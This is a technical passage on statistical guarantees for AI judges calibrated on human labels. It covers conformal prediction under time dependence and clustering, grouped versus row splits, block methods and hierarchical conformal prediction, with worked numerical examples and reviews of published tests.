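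*Retrain or not retrain* (2021), a paper on detecting changes in data, notes that permuting a dataset makes it exchangeable but not i.i.d., so the 500 shuffled labels are exchangeable with each other. But a conformal guarantee also requires the new item to be exchangeable with them, and the team can't shuffle next month's items into last month's labels. If one afternoon of essay requests supplied 60 of the 500 labels, those 60 are still in the set after shuffling. Shuffling also removes the evidence of dependence unless the team keeps the timestamps.

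Shuffling items before people label them is much more useful, because it changes the labels. Mathur and colleagues recommend giving each worker a separate random order, which turns sequence effects into something close to independent noise. Shuffling also spreads a burst of similar requests over different sessions and versions of the guidelines, but it doesn't change how many items came from the burst, so the team should also draw items from a long enough period.

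### Two places where time dependence enters

The next item the judge sees may resemble the last few calibration items, and the calibration items may resemble each other. Ramos and colleagues separate these two effects for conformal prediction. They consider a stationary sequence of scores and a new score ℓ steps after the last calibration score. They then measure how far the distribution of coverage departs from the beta distribution that independent scores would give. The distance, roughly the average amount by which coverage would have to move to turn one distribution into the other, is at most

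$$\Delta_\ell + \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi n}}\,\left|\tau - \sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)}\right| + O(n^{-1/2})$$

Here Δ_ℓ measures the link between the calibration set and the new item, and it shrinks as ℓ grows. The middle term measures the dependence among the n calibration scores. The target coverage is γ, and τ² is γ(1 − γ) plus a term for the correlations between scores. The last term is a remainder of unknown size that may shrink no faster than the middle term, so a team can't get a guarantee by plugging in its own numbers. The formula still shows which kind of dependence fades with time.

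Their example is the AR(1) process, in which each score is a times the previous score plus fresh random noise, scaled so that every score has a standard normal distribution. If the last calibration score is T_n and the cutoff is q, the coverage ℓ steps later is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{q - a^{\ell}\,T_n}{\sqrt{1-a^{2\ell}}}\right)$$

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

Suppose a is 0.6 and the cutoff is 1.28, the 90th percentile. After a high last calibration score of 1.5, the next score has only a 68% chance of falling below the cutoff. If the last score was −1.5, the chance is 99.7%. Ten steps after the high score, the chance is back to 89.8%. This dependence on the last calibration score hardly matters to a company that runs its judge for a year, since almost all the items come long after calibration.

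Waiting longer does not reduce the dependence among the calibration scores, because the cutoff is already fixed. With a = 0.6, whether one score falls below the cutoff has a correlation of about 0.32 with whether its neighbor does, and the design effect is about 2.4. This raises the standard deviation of coverage with 500 labels from 1.3 to 2.1 percentage points. Having five outputs per prompt with an intraclass correlation of 0.3 would have about the same effect.

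### How much average coverage can fall

*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) gives a bound that applies to any departure from exchangeability. It involves swapping a calibration item with the new item and asking how much this changes the distribution of the whole sequence. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. As *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) writes the result, coverage is at least

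$$1 - \alpha - \sum_{i=1}^{n} \tilde w_i\, d_{TV}(Z, Z^i)$$

where Z is the original sequence, Zⁱ is the sequence after swapping item i with the new item, and the w̃ are weights that the user fixes in advance. Ordinary conformal prediction gives every item a weight of 1/(n + 1). If the data are exchangeable, all the distances are zero and nothing is lost.

The bound suits data that change gradually, where the user can give old items less weight. It can be useless for a stable sequence with strong dependence between neighbors. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) point out that a swap can change the joint distribution substantially, because it moves both items away from their neighbors. In an AR(1) sequence with a = 0.99, most swaps would create an obvious jump, so most of the distances would be close to 1 and the guaranteed coverage would be close to zero.

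Yet average coverage in such a sequence is close to its target. Oliveira, Orenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data*, ran ordinary split conformal prediction on simulated AR(1) data with a 90% target. Average coverage stayed above 89% for values of a up to 0.99, but fell to 81% at 0.999 and 77% at 0.9999. They also predicted minute-by-minute returns for an exchange rate, an oil price and a stock index throughout 2021, always calibrating on the latest 500 points. Average coverage was slightly below 90% for all three. As with clusters, however, a stable average is a poor guide to how far off coverage from a single calibration set can be.

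Both papers explain these results through mixing, the assumption that labels far enough apart are nearly independent. The coefficient β(τ) is the total variation distance between the true joint distribution of past and future labels, with a gap of τ labels between them, and the distribution they would have if past and future were independent. Barber and Pananjady prove that ordinary conformal prediction on a stationary sequence loses at most

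$$\min_{\tau}\left\{\frac{\tau}{n+1} + 2\beta(\tau)\right\}$$

of its coverage, if the scores come from a model trained on separate data. The first term arises because the proof deletes τ labels to create a gap, and deleting τ scores can move the rank of the cutoff by at most τ places. If labels separated by a gap of 25 are independent, a method with a 90% target and 500 labels still covers at least 85%. The bound cannot be improved by much in general, since with a 90% target some stationary sequences lose more than a fifth of the amount it allows.

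### Moving whole blocks

Ordinary conformal prediction allows the new item to be swapped with any calibration item. *Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Methods for Predictive Machine Learning* (Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu, 2018) modifies the method to move whole blocks of consecutive items instead, so most neighboring items stay together.

Suppose the team divides its 500 labels into 20 blocks of 25 and wants to predict how many disagreements the next 25 verdicts will contain. It guesses a number and adds a block with that many disagreements to the end of the sequence, making 21. It then rotates the sequence one block at a time, moving the block at one end to the other, until every block has been last once. The p-value of the guess is the share of these 21 arrangements in which the last block has at least as many disagreements as the guess. The team keeps every guess with a p-value above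 10%.

If the two worst of the old blocks had 6 and 5 disagreements, a guess of 6 has a p-value of 2/21, just under 10%, and a guess of 5 has a p-value of 3/21. The team therefore predicts at most 5 disagreements in the next 25 verdicts. With 21 blocks, no p-value can be lower than 1/21, so a team that wanted 99% confidence could not exclude any guess. Chernozhukov and colleagues also allow shifts of a single item, which would give 525 arrangements here. But successive arrangements would then share nearly all the labels in their last block, so the information would increase much less than the number of arrangements.

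The method is exact for exchangeable data. For dependent data, the error bound includes six times the largest gap between the distribution of scores over the arrangements and their true distribution. With about 20 blocks, a gap of 0.1 would not be surprising, and it would add 60 percentage points to the bound. The method may work much better in practice, but the theorem gives no useful guarantee with so few blocks. The method also limits disagreements in one short block, while the certificate limits the judge's long-run selective risk. A limit of five disagreements in 25 verdicts, or 20%, is reasonable for a short block but not for long-run risk.

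### Separated blocks and the choice of length

To limit the long-run rate, statisticians often treat blocks as nearly independent units, as Oliveira and colleagues do in their proof. They cut the calibration set into 2m blocks of a labels each and treat the odd-numbered and even-numbered blocks separately. Within each group, any two blocks have at least one full block between them, so the proof can replace them with independent blocks, and each replacement adds only a small error. The errors for both groups total 4(m − 1)β(a), which the proof subtracts from the permitted failure probability. The proof then applies a standard inequality for independent quantities. A team that uses the result still runs ordinary split conformal prediction, because the blocks exist only in the proof.

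With 500 labels in blocks of 25, m is 10. Even if the separated blocks are completely independent, guaranteed coverage is about 25 percentage points below the target, or roughly 65% for a 90% target. Blocks of 5 would reduce this gap to about 12 points. But the added penalty for dependence between the separated blocks would be 196 times β(5) instead of 36 times β(25), which is acceptable only if labels five places apart are already almost independent.

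Barber and Pananjady's limit for a gap of 25 was only 5 points, but it covers just the average over calibration sets. The framework of Oliveira and colleagues also gives high-probability statements. They sketch an extension to other kinds of risk, but it requires a loss that either never rises or never falls as the threshold increases. Selective risk can do both, so the extension does not cover a judge that abstains.

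A team can also estimate a standard error by computing the disagreement rate in each block and measuring how much these rates vary. This method treats adjacent blocks as independent. Short blocks miss correlations that extend past their edges, while long blocks leave few rates to compare. The table applies the method to the two patterns of correlation from earlier. The short-lived one starts at 0.3 and has a true design effect of 1.9. The long-lived one starts at 0.05 and has a true design effect of 2.9.

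| Block length | Number of blocks | Average design effect found, short-lived | Average design effect found, long-lived | Multiplier for a 90% bound | Typical upper bound, long-lived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.30 | 9.8% |
| 25 | 20 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.33 | 10.2% |
| 50 | 10 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.38 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 1.53 | 11.0% |

Blocks of 25 work well for the short-lived correlation. For the long-lived one, they capture less than half of the extra variance, although that is enough to make the certificate fail. With blocks of 10, the judge would wrongly pass. Blocks of 100 get closest to the true design effect, but with only five blocks, the estimated standard error would typically be off by about a third. A sensible check is to try several block lengths and see whether the estimated design effect levels off.

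Leaving gaps between the blocks makes them more independent but wastes labels. If the team kept only every second 25-label block, it would have ten blocks and 250 labels. With the short-lived correlation, the bound would be about 11.2%, compared with 10.2% for all 20 blocks.

All these methods assume that the process is stable and that dependence fades with distance in time. Annotators can break the second assumption because one person's labels from the first and last weeks are still linked. Time blocks therefore can't replace grouping by annotator. Shared prompts are easier to handle. If the team labels all five outputs for a prompt in a row, a block of 25 labels contains five whole prompts, so the variation between blocks already includes the effect of sharing a prompt.

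There is also little direct evidence on how well these methods would work for AI judges. Chernozhukov, Oliveira, Barber, Ramos and their co-authors illustrate their results with simulated sequences, and Oliveira and colleagues also use the financial series. None of the four papers calibrates a judge on human labels.

### Testing whether order matters

A team with a finished calibration set can start by counting the neighboring pairs in which the judge disagrees with people on both labels. The running example has 499 neighboring pairs and 40 disagreements. If the disagreements were in random order, about 3 pairs would have two of them. The expected number rises to about 7 if the correlation between neighbors is 0.11, and to about 14 if it is 0.3. The team can also count these pairs in thousands of shuffled copies of the set to see how large a number chance alone would produce.

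If the team labeled the outputs for each prompt together, it should shuffle whole prompts instead of single labels. Otherwise, the test will mostly detect dependence within prompts, because 400 of the 499 pairs share a prompt.

Conformal test martingales do a similar job while labels are still arriving. *On the Detection of Concept Changes in Time-Varying Data Stream* (2012) traces the idea to work by Vovk and colleagues in 2003. Each new label gets a p-value based on its rank among all labels so far, with ties broken at random. If the labels are exchangeable, these p-values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that they are not uniform, at odds that would be fair if they were. Under exchangeability, the chance that the capital ever reaches 10 is at most 10%, so the team can check after every label and raise an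 alarm if the capital reaches 10. The gambler must see only the p-values. *Betting on Moments* (2026) explains that if the bets could use the full data, any game that was fair under exchangeability would leave the capital unchanged.

In *Conformal testing* (2021), Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman designed such bets for sequences of zeros and ones in which each value depends on the previous one. A judge's agreements and disagreements form a sequence of this kind. In simulations, their main method did almost as well as a benchmark based on the exact process that generated the data. An older betting strategy, the Simple Jumper, performed poorly on the same data, so a team has to choose bets that match the dependence it expects.

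In the running example, if neighboring labels had a correlation of 0.3, a gambler who knew the pattern would typically multiply the capital more than a millionfold over 500 labels. With a correlation of 0.11, which is enough to overturn the certificate, the capital would grow only about tenfold, which is barely enough for an alarm. A gambler who had to guess the pattern would do worse. A test that raises no alarm is therefore weak evidence that the certificate is safe.

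An alarm doesn't distinguish a stable run from a trend, and only a stable run calls for a block correction. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews versions of these tests that limit how often false alarms occur over a long period, which would suit a team that keeps collecting human labels after deployment. The tests detect only departures from exchangeability. Shuffling the labels beforehand makes them exchangeable, so the tests can't detect dependence between labels from the same prompt or annotator, however strong it is.

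## Why random splits do not reveal the problem

Researchers studying AI judges usually test a guarantee by simulation. They randomly divide one pool of human-labeled examples into a calibration set and a test set, choose a threshold on the first, and measure agreement on the second. They repeat this, often 1,000 times, and count how often the judge meets its target. A row split assigns each label separately, while a grouped split keeps whole clusters, such as all the labels for a prompt, in the same set.

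Splitting the rows at random makes the labels exchangeable even when they are dependent, so this kind of split can test a procedure's arithmetic but not whether dependence undermines its guarantee.

### Why the rows are always exchangeable

Given a fixed pool of N rows, a random split puts the rows in random order, with all N! orders equally likely, and takes the first n as the calibration set. Rearranging the shuffled list by a rule chosen beforehand, such as swapping the first and last rows, never turns two different orders into the same one, so all N! orders are still equally likely. The joint distribution of the list is unchanged, which means the rows are exchangeable.

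The argument does not depend on where the rows came from, so it holds even if one annotator supplied every label or the pool is a single row copied 1,000 times. Split conformal prediction must therefore reach its target coverage on average over the splits.

The Clopper–Pearson bound should also hold. At a fixed threshold, the number of disagreements in the calibration half follows a hypergeometric distribution, because the half is drawn without replacement from a fixed pool. This distribution is narrower than the binomial that the bound assumes, so the bound is, if anything, slightly conservative for the pool's disagreement rate.

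A toy case shows how much a row split can hide. Suppose a pool has 1,000 accepted labels, five for each of 200 prompts, and the judge agrees with people on either all five outputs for a prompt or none of them. (Ramos and colleagues used the same extreme case for conformal scores.) The judge disagrees on 20 prompts, so the pool's disagreement rate is exactly 10%. Each half of the pool is as large as the running example's calibration set and passes if it has 40 or fewer disagreements. If one half passes, the other has at least 60, or 12%, and the certificate is false.

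In a row split, all five labels for a prompt land in the same half only about 6% of the time, so the two halves contain mostly the same prompts. Only about 2% of row splits produce a false certificate. In a grouped split, the calibration half passes if it receives 8 or fewer of the 20 bad prompts, which happens 24% of the time.

| How the disagreements cluster | False certificates, row split | False certificates, grouped split | False certificates, new sample of 100 prompts |
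|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 2% | 2% | 7.5% |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.3 | 2% | about 9% | 17% |
| Identical labels for each prompt | 2% | 24% | 32% |

The row-split column is constant because a row split never uses the prompt identifiers. Someone could shuffle the identifiers among the rows and every split would give the same result. The last column assumes a true risk of 10%. Its figures are higher because half of a fixed pool can't stray as far from the pool's rate as a new sample can from the population's. (The normal approximation used earlier gave 28% for identical labels. The exact figure is higher because the count can change only in steps of five.)

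### Tests of certificates for AI judges

Besides Jung and colleagues and Badshah and colleagues, two more recent papers tested guarantees for AI judges in this way. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had judges pick the best of several answers. Its method uses conformal prediction to make a shortlist, then picks from it or abstains. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) built conformal prediction sets for scores from 1 to 5 on summaries from SummEval.

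| Test | Calibration labels | Random splits | Result | Do prompts repeat in the pool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jung and colleagues, TL;DR | 500 | 1,000 | 90% agreement met in 90.8% of splits | Probably |
| Jung and colleagues, Chatbot Arena | 500 | 1,000 | 85% agreement met in 91.0% of splits | Only if users typed the same thing |
| Badshah and colleagues, MT-Bench | 1,000 | 1,000 | Average risk of 9.7% to 9.9%, target 10% | Yes, about 25 rows per question |
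| Li and colleagues, four datasets | About 1,500 | 1,000 | 81% agreement met in 90.1% to 97.1% of splits | The construction allows it |
| Gupta and Kumar, SummEval | 120 | 20 | Average coverage of 92.8% to 100%, target 90% | Yes, 8 summaries per article |

None of the four papers describes keeping all the labels for a prompt on one side of the split. Their tests would have given much the same results with or without harmful clustering, so they don't show whether any of the certificates failed.

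Jung and colleagues got results close to the 90% success rate that their theorem guarantees, including 90.2% on a third dataset, Auto-J, with 392 calibration labels. Testing on random splits could detect some mistakes. When they chose the threshold from the observed disagreement rate, without an upper bound, GPT-4-turbo met the target in only 47.5% of splits on TL;DR. Their pool probably contained repeated posts, since the public TL;DR data has several comparisons for many posts, but they don't report how many posts were repeated.

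They also ran something close to a grouped split, the experiment described earlier in which the calibration and test data had no chatbots in common. At a target of 85%, the success rate was again 91.0%, although the acceptance rate fell from 63.2% to 55.4%. This is evidence that the procedure's success did not depend on shared chatbots, but the experiment did not test whether it depended on shared prompts.

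Badshah and colleagues sampled 2,000 comparisons from MT-Bench, which has only 80 questions, so prompts must repeat. A question with 25 comparisons would fall entirely into one half about once in 17 million random splits, so the judge was in effect always tested on the questions used to calibrate it. Their main result is an average over splits, and clustering mostly affects the spread around the average, so even a grouped split might have left that average near 10%.

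Li and colleagues built each example from the answer people preferred and randomly chosen other answers to the same query. A query with many answers could supply several examples, all with the same preferred answer. They kept 3,000 queries per dataset and made about 3,000 examples, so repeats may be uncommon.

The same paper reports that the procedure of Jung and colleagues, adapted to ten candidate answers, succeeded in only 47% to 79% of splits. Dependence can't explain this, because splitting by row hides its effect. Li and colleagues attribute the low success rates to confidence scores that no longer rise steadily with agreement, but the fixed-sequence argument holds whether or not they do. Some of the figures also conflict. With Llama-3-8B as the judge on TL;DR, one version of the older procedure had an average agreement of 77%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points across splits.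 With that mean and standard deviation, agreement can reach 81% in at most about a third of splits, yet the reported success rate is 53.8%. The paper's success rates are therefore hard to interpret.

Gupta and Kumar used 30 articles with eight summaries each. Their prediction sets met the coverage target for all 16 combinations of four judges and four qualities, but some of the sets were nearly useless. For fluency, the average set contained between 4.76 and 4.99 of the five possible scores, and a set with all five always includes the correct score.

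Gupta and Kumar's data suggest that problems are concentrated in particular articles. When Mistral-Small compared summaries for coherence, circular preferences (A over B, B over C, C over A) made up 4.1% of all triples on average but 30.4% for one article. Gupta and Kumar also found that different judges tend to get wide prediction sets on the same items, and concluded that some documents are inherently hard. This evidence is weaker because, with a given cutoff, the width of a set depends only on the judge's score. A score near the end of the scale gets a narrower set because there is less room on one side. Two judges that give similar scores will therefore get similar widths whether or not the document is hard.

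### Certifying the rest of a batch

A row split is the right test for one purpose, which is estimating how often the judge is wrong on the unlabeled outputs from the same set. Suppose a team has run 100 versions of a chatbot on 100 prompts, and the judge has accepted all 10,000 outputs. People label 500 outputs drawn at random, and the team will use the judge's verdicts for the other 9,500. The judge disagrees with 40 of the 500 labels.

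The random draw makes the labeled outputs exchangeable with the unlabeled ones, even if disagreements cluster strongly by prompt. A hypergeometric calculation gives an upper bound of about 9.8% for the disagreement rate on the other 9,500 outputs, almost the same as the binomial bound, so the judge passes. Shared prompts do not invalidate the certificate because it covers only these 100 prompts, and the sample was drawn from all of them.

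The same 500 labels would not be enough to certify the judge for new prompts. For that purpose, the 100 prompts are a sample from a larger population, and their average difficulty may differ from that of future prompts. Each label shares its prompt with about 4.9 others in the sample on average, so with an intraclass correlation of 0.3, the design effect is about 2.5 and the approximate upper bound rises to about 11%.

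The published tests are limited in the same way. Badshah and colleagues had all 80 MT-Bench questions on both sides of their split, so their result is directly relevant to someone who wants a judge to finish labeling a half-labeled set of MT-Bench comparisons. Most teams instead want to use a judge on prompts that nobody has labeled yet.

### Splitting by prompt or annotator

A team can find out whether dependence matters by running both kinds of split on its own labels and comparing the results. For the grouped split, it randomly assigns whole prompts to the calibration side or the test side, runs the full threshold search on the calibration side, and checks whether the selective risk on the test side exceeds the target. It repeats this many times, then does the same with a row split of the same size.

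The team should compare how often each split produces a false certificate and how widely the test results vary, because comparing only the average risk could miss the problem. To check the code, the team can shuffle the prompt identifiers and rerun the grouped split, which should give about the same results as the row split.

In the running example, each half of the 500 labels has about 250 and passes with 18 or fewer disagreements. Since the pool has 40 disagreements, the other half's disagreement rate exceeds 10% only if the calibration half has 14 or fewer. That happens in about 3.5% of row splits and, if the intraclass correlation is 0.3, in about 11% of grouped splits. Because 11% is close to the permitted failure rate of 10%, the effect of clustering is clear only when compared with the 3.5%.

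The right grouping depends on what will be new after deployment. If the judge will be used on new prompts but its verdicts only have to match the same five reviewers, the team should split by prompt and let the reviewers appear on both sides. If the reviewers will be new too, the calibration and test sides must share neither prompts nor reviewers. Splitting both the prompts and the reviewers in half leaves about a quarter of the labels for calibration and a quarter for testing. The team can't use the other half, because those labels pair a prompt from one side with a reviewer from the other.

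More splits don't make up for too few clusters. With five reviewers, there are only ten ways to choose two for the test side. Even 1,000 splits of 100 prompts reuse the same prompts, so they reduce simulation noise but add no information about other prompts. A grouped split also misses any cluster that the team hasn't identified, such as paraphrases stored under different identifiers.

Splitting data by group can test whether a guarantee holds, but it doesn't restore a guarantee that fails. *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance* (2026) used conformal prediction to check passport-style photographs. In each of its five partitions, 55 people's images were used for calibration and another 55 people's for testing. The paper notes that this keeps the same face from appearing in both sets but does not make the images exchangeable. On average, the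 person with the most images supplied about 8% of the calibration set. The paper's checks suggested that dependence among images of the same person did not produce the main finding, but it leaves a formal guarantee for clustered images to future work.

### What comparisons in other fields found

None of the four papers on judges compares a split by row with a split by prompt. The nearest measurements come from Noonan, who compared drawing individual rows with drawing whole clusters for conformal cutoffs. Noonan drew from a pool instead of splitting the data into two halves, but the measurements show the same effect.

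In the data on partial solutions to 500 questions, Noonan set a cutoff on each sample and measured its coverage over the whole pool. The middle 90% of coverage values ranged from 88.8% to 89.4% when sampling individual rows, and from 87.6% to 90.5% when sampling whole questions. The standard deviation was 4.46 times as large with whole questions. Shuffling the rows among the questions almost eliminated the difference.

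That result required adding a little random noise to break ties, because the original scores took only nine values and two-thirds of the scores were zero. Without the noise, drawing whole questions increased the standard deviation by only 9%. Clustering can therefore have little effect on coverage when scores are coarse, even if they are strongly correlated.

Noonan also drew samples of about 1,000 sentences from a collection of news articles. At a 90% target, drawing sentences individually gave the precision of about 1,019 independent sentences, as expected, while drawing whole documents gave the precision of 485.

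Random row splits can also hide a coverage shortfall. PASC, a conformal method for finding names in text, was calibrated on 1,000 examples and tested on a separate set of 500. At a 95% target, coverage on the original test set was 90.6%. When the 1,500 scores were pooled and randomly split 200 times, coverage averaged 95.0%. At a 90% target, the figures were 86.0% and 90.2%.

Noonan, who reports these figures, points out that the gap alone doesn't establish that clustering caused it. At the 95% target, the gap is about 3.7 times the standard deviation expected for independent examples. If the examples were as strongly clustered as the news sentences, the gap would still be nearly three standard deviations, so the two original sets probably also differed in content. Random splitting removed the difference, whatever its cause.

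### Estimating the intraclass correlation

A team can also estimate the correlation directly from its calibration labels. For each of the b clusters, count the accepted labels m_j and the disagreements x_j. Without clustering, x_j would differ from its expected value, m_j times the overall disagreement rate R̂, only by binomial chance. The estimated design effect compares the actual spread with the binomial one:

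$$\hat D = \frac{b}{b-1}\cdot\frac{\sum_j (x_j - m_j\hat R)^2}{n\hat R(1-\hat R)}$$

This adapts a formula that Noonan uses for cutoffs. If every cluster has m labels, the estimated intraclass correlation is (D̂ − 1)/(m − 1).

Suppose the 40 disagreements in the running example fall as follows: 78 prompts have none, 12 have one, 4 have two, 4 have three, and 2 have four. The squared differences from the average of 0.4 add up to 80. The formula gives a design effect of 2.2, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.30.

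The standard error of that correlation is about 0.07, so a rough 95% interval runs from 0.16 to 0.44. Even the low end implies a design effect of about 1.6, well above the value of about 1.25 at which the certificate fails. In this case the estimate is precise enough to reject the certificate, although the effective sample size could still be between about 180 and 300.

The estimate also depends heavily on a few prompts. Without the two prompts that have four disagreements each, it drops from 0.30 to 0.20. A team with only 20 prompts and the same pattern would have a standard error of about 0.15, so it could barely distinguish a correlation of 0.3 from zero. With so few clusters, the standard error is also unreliable. Resampling whole prompts and recalculating the estimate measures the uncertainty better, but it can't account for kinds of prompts missing from the sample.

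The choice of estimator also matters when cluster sizes vary. For the news sentences at the 90% level, Noonan estimated a correlation of 0.037 with the counting method and 0.063 with a standard analysis of variance, which weights the documents differently. The predicted effective sample size was 497 with the counting method and 372 with the analysis of variance, while the measured value was 485. The counting method was more accurate on this collection of articles, but one comparison doesn't show that it always will be.

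## Conformal corrections at the cluster level

Ordinary conformal prediction assumes that a new output is exchangeable with every labeled one, which fails if the output comes from a new prompt. Several methods replace this assumption with a weaker one about whole clusters. They guarantee coverage on average over calibration sets, but they do not bound selective risk, which requires other methods.

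Suppose the judge and a person each score outputs from 1 to 5, and the team has 500 human scores, five for each of 100 prompts. For each output, the team records the absolute difference between the two scores. A conformal method uses these differences to choose a cutoff. If the cutoff is 1 and the judge gives a new output a 4, the prediction set is 3, 4 and 5.

### Reordering prompts and reordering outputs

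Lee, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data*, define the weaker assumption, hierarchical exchangeability. Let Z̃ₖ be the list of labels in cluster k, with K calibration clusters and one new cluster. The first condition is that reordering the clusters leaves the joint distribution unchanged:

$$(\tilde Z_1,\dots,\tilde Z_{K+1}) \overset{d}{=} (\tilde Z_{\sigma(1)},\dots,\tilde Z_{\sigma(K+1)}) \quad\text{for every permutation } \sigma$$

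The second is that reordering the labels inside any one cluster also leaves it unchanged, given the cluster's size m:

$$(\tilde Z_1,\dots,\tilde Z_k,\dots,\tilde Z_{K+1}) \overset{d}{=} (\tilde Z_1,\dots,(Z_{k,\pi(1)},\dots,Z_{k,\pi(m)}),\dots,\tilde Z_{K+1})$$

Neither condition allows a swap between a label from one prompt and a label from another, which would separate labels that belong together.

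Both conditions hold if the team draws its prompts at random from the traffic the judge will be used on and samples the outputs for each prompt in the same way. If the five outputs come from five different chatbots, always in the same order, the second condition fails. The team can restore it by shuffling the outputs within each prompt, provided the new output comes from one of the same five chatbots, chosen at random.

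Labels crossed by prompt and annotator are harder to handle. Suppose five annotators each label one output for every prompt, always in the same order. Swapping the first two labels of one prompt changes which labels share an annotator across prompts, so the second condition fails. Shuffling the labels within each prompt solves this if the certificate covers only these five annotators.

Grouping by prompt still fails the first condition if a new reviewer will assess the new prompt, because any two calibration prompts have reviewers in common but the new prompt shares none with them. Grouping by reviewer fails too, because the old reviewers have prompts in common and the new reviewer assesses a new prompt. Grouping by reviewer does work if each reviewer has a separate set of prompts and the team shuffles each reviewer's labels, but then the example has only five clusters.

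### Four methods for a new cluster

*Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) proposed four methods for predicting an observation from a new cluster. Lee and colleagues restate them for a single cutoff, which is the form needed for a judge's gaps.

To pool distribution functions, the team computes the share of each prompt's gaps that are at or below a value t. It then averages these shares over the prompts and takes the smallest t at which the average reaches 90%. Every prompt therefore counts equally, however many labels it has. Dunn and colleagues proved that, if the outcome is continuous, coverage approaches 90% as the number of clusters grows, though it can fall short with few clusters.

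**Double conformal** splits the permitted 10% error in two. It first finds a 95% conformal cutoff within each prompt, then applies the conformal rule at 95% to the 100 resulting cutoffs. Coverage is at least 90% if all clusters have the same size. But a finite 95% cutoff within a prompt requires at least 19 outputs. With only five, the cutoff is infinite, so the prediction set always contains all five possible scores.

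To subsample once, the team picks one output per prompt at random and runs ordinary split conformal prediction on those 100 gaps, which are independent if the prompts are. The cutoff is the 91st smallest gap, and coverage is at least 90%. The method discards 400 of the 500 labels, and a different random draw can give a different cutoff.

In repeated subsampling, the team repeatedly draws one output per prompt. In each draw, a candidate score for the new output gets a p-value equal to the share of the 101 gaps, including the candidate's own, that are at least as large as the candidate's. The team averages the p-values over the draws and keeps the candidates whose average exceeds 10%. The original guarantee was only 80%, because an average of valid p-values can be too small by a factor of up to two.

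Dunn and colleagues simulated groups of 100 observations each, with equal variance between and within groups, and set a 90% coverage target. Double conformal prediction had nearly 100% coverage. Pooling had coverage below 90% with about 35 groups or fewer, while the two subsampling methods tended to have coverage above 90% until there were many groups.

Repeated subsampling also gave steadier results than a single subsample. On one dataset of 100 groups, the lower end of the interval from a single subsample ranged from −3.7 to −1.2, depending on which observations the method drew. With 100 subsamples per run, the upper end stayed between 2.4 and 2.7.

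The three methods were also compared on the reaction times of 18 drivers, measured on nine days of restricted sleep. When each driver was predicted from the other 17, average coverage was 87% with pooling, 94% with a single subsample, and 95% with repeated subsampling. Pooling had only nine drivers to set its cutoff, because it used the other eight to fit the prediction model.

### Weights for prompts and a weight at infinity

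Hierarchical conformal prediction, or HCP, is the method that Lee and colleagues proposed. With K calibration clusters, Nₖ labels in cluster k and gaps sₖ,ᵢ, the cutoff is the smallest t for which

$$\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\#\{i : s_{k,i}\le t\}}{N_k}\;\ge\;1-\alpha$$

The left side is the weighted share of gaps that are at most t. Each calibration prompt gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its labels. The new prompt gets the remaining 1/(K + 1).

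To see why this works, suppose the team already knew the new prompt's gaps. Under hierarchical exchangeability, the new output's gap behaves like one chosen by picking at random one of the 101 prompts and then one of that prompt's outputs. It therefore falls at or below the 90% quantile of the full weighted distribution at least 90% of the time. The team doesn't know the new prompt's gaps, so it treats them all as infinite, which can only raise the cutoff.

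The theorem guarantees average coverage of at least 1 − α. If gaps from different clusters never tie, coverage is also at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1), which is 92.0% with 100 prompts and a 90% target. Whole-number scores often produce ties, so a judge's coverage can exceed this upper bound.

The theorem also improves two of the older guarantees. Pooling gives the same cutoff as HCP with a slightly lower target, so its average coverage is at least (1 − α)K/(K + 1), which is 89.1% here, even if the outcome is not continuous. Repeated subsampling is HCP applied to a resampled calibration set, which raises its guarantee from 80% to 90% if the cluster sizes are also exchangeable.

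### From the 451st gap to the 455th

In the example, each of the 500 gaps has a weight of 1/505. The cutoff is the smallest gap at which the cumulative weight reaches 0.9. Since 0.9 × 505 is 454.5, HCP uses the 455th smallest gap, while ordinary split conformal prediction uses the 451st.

| Method | Cutoff in the example | Guaranteed average coverage for a new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | 451st of 500 | 89.3% |
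| Pooling distribution functions | 450th of 500 | 89.1% |
| Double conformal | Infinite | 90% |
| Subsampling once | 91st of 100 | 90% |
| Repeated subsampling, many draws | About the 455th of 500 | 90% |
| HCP | 455th of 500 | 90% |

The 89.3% for the ordinary method follows from the HCP theorem. With a target of 451/505, or about 89.3%, HCP would choose the 451st gap, which is also the ordinary cutoff, so the ordinary method has the same guarantee when all prompts have five labels. Clustering can therefore push its average coverage at most 0.7 percentage points below the 90% target. With whole-number scores, the 451st and 455th gaps will often be equal.

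The correction does little to reduce the variation in coverage between calibration sets. If each prompt's five gaps are identical, the 451st and 455th gaps both belong to the 91st prompt, so the two methods choose the same cutoff. Coverage then has the Beta(91, 10) distribution described earlier and is below 90% for 45% of teams.

With a correlation of 0.3 at the cutoff, HCP raises average coverage from about 90.0% to 90.8%, but the standard deviation stays at roughly 2 points, so about a third of teams would still have coverage below 90%. HCP restores the marginal guarantee but doesn't provide a high-probability one.

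HCP makes more difference when cluster size is related to difficulty. In the earlier example with skipped outputs, 50 easy prompts had eight labels each and 50 hard prompts had two. Suppose the judge is more than one point away from the human score on 4% of the easy labels and 24% of the hard ones. Then 460 of the 500 gaps are at most 1, so the ordinary method accepts a cutoff of 1. But that cutoff covers only 86% of outputs for new prompts, half of which are hard. HCP gives each hard label four times the weight of an easy one. The gaps of at most 1 then have a total weight of only 85%, so HCP gives a larger cutoff.

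This works because HCP allows a cluster's size to depend on its difficulty. HCP still assumes that the labeled outputs for a prompt resemble the skipped ones. If annotators skip only the worst outputs, no weighting of the remaining labels can make up for the missing ones.

### When there are too few clusters

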